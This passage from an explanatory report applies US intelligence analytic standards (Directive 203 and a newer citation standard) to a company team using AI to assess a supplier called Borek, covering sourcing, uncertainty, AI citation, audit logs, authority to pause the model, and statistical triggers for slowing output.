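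Some analysts already work under rules that cover much of this. The US Congress passed a reform law in 2004, after official commissions had examined the attacks of 11 September 2001 and intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The law led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, according to the Belfer Center (2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

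The directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain what is uncertain and why, and separate information from assumptions and judgements. They must also consider other explanations and say when a judgement has changed. Words for probability have fixed meanings, such as 20–45% for "unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely". Confidence in the evidence is distinct from probability, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. Each agency must regularly evaluate its reports against these standards and train its analysts in them every year.

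The table applies three of these requirements to Borek and adds what a reader would need to know about the use of AI.

| Requirement | What the analyst might write about Borek | What AI use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | One regional newspaper reported a missed payment. No official filing confirms it. | Which model and version found the article, which documents it searched, and that an analyst opened the article |
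| Uncertainty | Borek is unlikely to stop deliveries this year. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have little information about its finances. | An estimate of what the process misses, here between a fifth and three-fifths of important findings |
| Assumptions | We assume that the factory keeps a week's stock of Borek's parts. | The definitions the model used, such as counting a delivery as late if it arrives after the agreed date |

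Directive 203 doesn't mention AI, but a newer US standard on citing public and commercial information does. Pangea Research explains that the December 2024 version requires analysts to cite AI tools in enough detail for a reader to judge what a tool contributed and how far to trust it. A model's name alone isn't enough, because the same model can give different results with a different prompt or settings. Federal News Network reports that the standard is unclassified, so companies can use it as a template.

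Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University goes further in an essay published by the CIA (2026). Pfaff recommends that analysts mark which parts of a report came from AI and describe the prompts, and that agencies keep audit logs and investigate when AI-derived judgements have led to mistakes. These recommendations are not official policy. They would make the audit in the previous section much easier, but a log of prompts can't show that anyone checked the answers.

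The National Intelligence University reports that agencies have struggled with the directive's requirement to state confidence because the directive never defined the confidence levels, so analysts used them inconsistently. A company that asks its staff to label findings "verified by a human" will have the same trouble unless it specifies what a person must do before applying the label.

### Who can stop the flow

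Reviewers who can't keep up need someone with the authority to reduce the volume of output, even if whoever ordered it objects. In the supplier team, authority could be divided as follows.

The analyst who signs the briefing should be able to hold back any finding or refuse to sign. The team's manager should be able to cut the number of findings, pause the model or postpone the briefing without asking the purchasing department first. The head of purchasing may act on an unchecked claim, but should put that decision in writing and can't require an analyst to mark the claim as checked. Someone with no stake in how much the team produces, such as the head of risk, should be able to suspend the tool.

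Analysts also need a way to raise concerns if their manager is part of the problem. Directive 203 provides for an ombuds, an independent senior official who hears confidential complaints about bias or political pressure. Analysts from other agencies normally have to use their own agency's procedures first, but can go directly to the ombuds if they believe those procedures won't protect their confidentiality. A small company could give the same role to a director outside the analysts' department.

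Agreeing in advance on what will trigger a slowdown helps, because people under deadline pressure can usually find a reason to carry on. A coverage ratio below 1 should trigger one immediately. The team could also slow down whenever its analysts recognise 16 or fewer of 20 inserted findings. If their true recognition rate were 90%, this rule would cause an unnecessary slowdown about 13% of the time. If the rate had fallen to 70%, the rule would detect the drop about 89% of the time. A trigger of 14 or fewer would cause almost no false alarms but would miss the same drop 40% of the time. Checking fewer findings for a week does the team little harm, so it should probably accept the extra false alarms.
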